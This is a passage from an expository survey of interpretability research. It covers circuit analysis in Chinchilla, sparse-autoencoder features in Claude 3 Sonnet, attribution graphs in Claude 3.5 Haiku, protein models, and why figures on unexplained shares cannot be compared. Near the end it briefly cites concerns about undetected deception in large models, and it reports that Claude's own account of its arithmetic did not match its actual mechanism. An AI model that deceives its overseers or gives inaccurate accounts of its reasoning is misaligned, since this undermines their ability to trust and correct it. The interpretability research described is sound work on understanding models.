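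There doesn't yet seem to be a published case in which someone found an unexplained feature in a protein model, worked out what it meant and confirmed it in the laboratory. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) identifies features that help predict properties such as resistance to heat, and offers hypotheses about those with no known function. Onkar Gujral, who led similar work at MIT, told MIT News that people could learn new biology by looking inside these models once the models are much more powerful.

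Published feature labels also need independent testing. One feature of Evo 2, a model of DNA, seemed to detect prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* tested it on a new set of genomes. In some, the feature was active in the right places, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations.

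Grandmasters learned new chess concepts from AlphaZero's own answers, but a new concept from a protein model needs experiments. Some of the data already exist, because laboratories have measured the effects of thousands of mutations in certain proteins. Researchers could look for unnamed features that turn off whenever a mutation stops the protein from working, then check whether any known function, shape or co-evolution pattern explains them. Features that none of these explained would be the best candidates so far for concepts that the model has and biologists lack.

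## What has been explained inside the largest general language models

General language models are broad, capable and large at once. Comparing behaviours within one model helps separate these factors, because the behaviours all come from the same network with the same training. If a researcher can explain how a model adds two numbers but not how it drafts a contract, the model's total number of parameters can't account for the difference.

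### Finding a circuit in Chinchilla

Early circuit studies used small language models. Researchers worked out the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried similar methods on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023).

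The team studied multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects from school biology to accounting. The model must know the right answer and also match it to its letter. The team scored three Chinchilla models both by the letter and by the text of the answer. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

| Parameters | Score by letter | Score by answer text |
|---|---|---|
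| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had apparently learned some answers but couldn't match them to their letters. Only the largest model beat chance on invented questions that required no knowledge, such as which option repeats a given word. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, rather than because matching answers to letters is difficult. They studied only the matching step, on six subjects on which the largest model did well.

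Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, for a total of 5,200 components. If the model's final rescaling step is held fixed, its score for each possible next token is the sum of the components' contributions, so the team could calculate every component's direct contribution by running the model once per question. Averaged over 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 perceptrons supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter's score.

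To check that these 45 components determined the answer, the team ran the model on one question but replaced the components' outputs with those from a second question. This recovered most of the model's performance on the second question. But the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when replaced one at a time, and the team had no satisfying explanation for this.

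The heads' attention patterns gave a rough picture of how the model chooses an answer. Some heads carry information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the option's label and copy its letter to the output. Other heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the answer, so they can't solve the task alone.

Methods developed on small models therefore still worked at 70 billion parameters, and fewer than 1% of the components directly produced the answer. The work was laborious, though, and the 45 components form only the end of the circuit. The team examined the earlier steps briefly and didn't look at individual neurons.

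### Where the Chinchilla explanation broke down

The team had more trouble saying what information the correct-letter heads use. On ordinary questions, they could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encode an option's place in the list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the questions.

Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference. When random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by prediction error. With the digits 1 to 4, the model itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

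The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an option's place in the list and partly to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe a head, but concluded that names such as "item number" were only approximately right. Descriptions that were easy to reason about left out details, and including those details made a description almost as complex as the original arithmetic.

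This difficulty did not come from superhuman skill, since a child can match an answer to its letter. The team also expected little superposition on such a narrow set of questions. They suggested, among other explanations, that Chinchilla may have learned a general rule that works best on lists labelled A to D, because it had probably seen far more of those than lists with random letters.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

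Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for the features themselves. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, so the result can't be placed on the trend with size that OpenAI found in the GPT-4 series.

Many of the features were more abstract than those from small models. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian, Korean and other languages, and also in pictures, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other errors in code. When the team held this feature at a high value on correct code, the model predicted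 an error message. When they held it at a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced.

These examples were hand-picked. For a fairer comparison, the team took 100 random features and 100 random neurons, had another Claude model describe each one, and tested how well the descriptions predicted new activations. The features did significantly better, but the scoring was automated, so the earlier doubts about such scores apply here too. The hand-picked features were also less specific when only weakly active. The team could check whether a concept was present when its feature was active, but had trouble measuring how often the concept appeared without activating the feature.

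### Rare concepts need enormous dictionaries

The largest of the three dictionaries was the one, mentioned earlier, that lacked features for many London boroughs. To find out which concepts get a feature, the team compared how often a concept's name appears in text with whether a dictionary had a feature for it. They did this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that common elements nearly always had a feature and rare elements usually didn't.

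The pattern was similar in all four groups and for all three dictionaries. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features that weren't dead, or slightly lower.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Working features | Frequency that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
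| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | about 1 in 3 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. One person reading one feature a minute would need more than 8,000 working years to get through a single layer. But the reconstruction can still contain information that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

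The rule shows how breadth could increase the total work of understanding a model. Suppose medicine makes up 1% of a general corpus, and a medical term appears once in a billion tokens overall. Within the medical text, it appears once in 10 million tokens. If the rule also holds for a model trained only on medicine, that model's dictionary would need about 10 million working features to include the term, instead of about a billion.

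But a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training data may matter more than its frequency in Sonnet's. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so they couldn't separate the two effects. The medical SAEs described earlier had features for specialised concepts in a general model, which suggests that at least some features are missing because of the SAEs rather than the model.

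### Tracing computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary for one layer can't show the steps a model takes from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, presents the method using an 18-layer model.

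Swapping in the transcoder gives a replacement model that is easier to read. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the real model, and keep the real model's attention patterns fixed. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. They then remove weak contributions and group similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the steps, called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test it by suppressing or adding features in the real model.

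Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento".

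The team also gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the dictionary lacks those words or because the model doesn't always plan.

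For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the team asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the graph. The method in the graph is unfamiliar to most people but easy to follow once described, so an unfamiliar method can still be one that people can learn.

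The memorised-table feature was also active in unexpected places, such as journal references. In one, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The team showed that the feature influences this prediction, but how the model recognises that it should add remains unexplained.

### How often tracing works

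Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to quantify precisely. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The researchers who built the tool also judged what counted as satisfying, whereas in the tests with image models, outsiders had to make correct predictions.

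When tracing works, a practised researcher can spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, before further checks. But each graph explains only one output token. At an hour per graph, tracing every token of a 400-token answer would take one person ten working weeks. The real figure should be lower, because many tokens wouldn't need a graph and graphs for related tokens would share features.

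Some features are shared across languages. When the team asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used much the same core features to answer. In a wider test on translated paragraphs, the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than those of a smaller, less capable model, especially between languages with different alphabets. This complicates the breadth explanation, because adding a language to the training data doesn't necessarily add a new feature for every idea. A larger or more capable model may need fewer features for each language, but the two models differed in both size and capability.

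In the same example, an important link between the "opposite" features and the answer seemed to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to. The method can't show this link because it takes the attention patterns as given.

In later studies of smaller models, simple prompts are still easier to explain than practical tasks. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of the work of interpreting graphs for Gemma-2-2B, but its tests cover only two-step factual questions like the one about Dallas. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines harder cases, 57 mistakes on benchmarks for following instructions, writing code and solving mathematics problems, and analyses the graphs of 23 in detail. It found some regularities, such as important layers in consistent places, but no structural property of the graphs sorted the mistakes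 into clearly separate types. The models in that study had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so the difficulty isn't confined to the largest models.

### What separates the explained behaviours from the rest

Researchers have best explained narrow behaviours, such as naming a capital, finishing a rhyme, adding two numbers and choosing a letter. These all have short prompts and an answer that depends on one word. This pattern is weak evidence about the breadth explanation, which concerns the training of the whole network. It also partly results from the tools, since a graph for one token suits a one-word answer far better than an essay.

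Superhuman skill doesn't explain the split either. People can do all of the explained tasks, but they can also follow instructions and write simple code, where explanations have been much messier. A test of the capability explanation would apply the same tool to two tasks of similar length and format, one at which the model outperforms the best people and one at which it doesn't. Neither the Chinchilla study nor the Claude studies did this.

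Of the possible explanations, frequency in the training data has the most direct evidence. In Sonnet, it predicted which concepts had a feature, and the account of Chinchilla's heads worked best for the most familiar labels. Rarity could also explain why no plans were found in half of the poems, if the dictionary had no features for some of the planned words. But most of this evidence concerns single concepts, and a behaviour can be hard to explain even when all its concepts are common. A researcher could test whether frequency matters for whole behaviours by tracing the same two-step question for many places, from famous cities to obscure villages, and keeping only the cases the model gets right. If the share of satisfying graphs falls steadily as the names get rarer, it does.

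### Why the unexplained shares can't be ranked

The figures for chess, protein and language models look as if they could be put in order.

| Network | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% | Variation in one layer's activations that the dictionary reproduces |
| Leela Chess Zero | More than 60% | Variation that the replacements reproduce in every layer |
| RumiFold | 91% | Variation that the dictionary reproduces in the part that stores a protein's fold |
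| Smallest ESM-2 | Fewer than 20% | Features that match an expert label |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Prompts for which tracing gave satisfying insight |

The last two rows measure something else, because a feature can have a label without explaining any behaviour. Every ESMC feature has a written description, so that model would score 100% by that measure. The first three rows aren't comparable with each other either. Sonnet's dictionaries used up to about 300 features per token on average, whereas the Leela replacements could use at most 30 of each kind per square, and allowing more active features makes reconstruction easier. The layers also differ. If a few large, simple signals make up most of the variation in a layer, a dictionary can score well by capturing only those, much as in the earlier tests on artificial data.

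A fairer comparison would measure how much worse each network performs when the account of it replaces the original parts. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-4 and expressed the loss as an equivalent cut in training computation. Someone could run the same test on Leela by finding the earlier training snapshot that plays as well as the network with its replacements. Both losses could then be compared as lost training, although this still wouldn't show how many of the features a person understands.

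### What the surveys offer as evidence

Surveys tend to give a cause for the opacity of large models without testing it against alternatives. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, Singh (2026) argues that the expressiveness that makes attention powerful also makes it opaque, and cites the thousands of heads in a 70-billion-parameter transformer as an example. Expressiveness here means how well a mechanism can represent relations between tokens, so the claim is about design, although the example is about size.

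Singh rates 21 methods for expressiveness and interpretability, but the ratings don't show a consistent trade-off. Standard attention gets 10 for expressiveness and 6 for interpretability, while Reformer, an approximation that needs less computation, gets 7 and 5. If expressiveness were the main cause of opacity, Reformer should be easier to interpret. Singh was the only rater, and says the interpretability score mainly reflects which tools and theories researchers have developed for each type of network, so a low score may mean that few people have tried to interpret that type.

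Barez and colleagues warn that the interpretability gap may widen with scale. The risks they mention are reasoning that nobody can trace yet, undetected deception and safety guarantees that fail unexpectedly. When they introduce the idea, they don't say whether size, breadth or capability would cause this. As they define it, the gap can also widen because models gain abilities faster than researchers explain them, even if each new ability is as easy to explain as the last.
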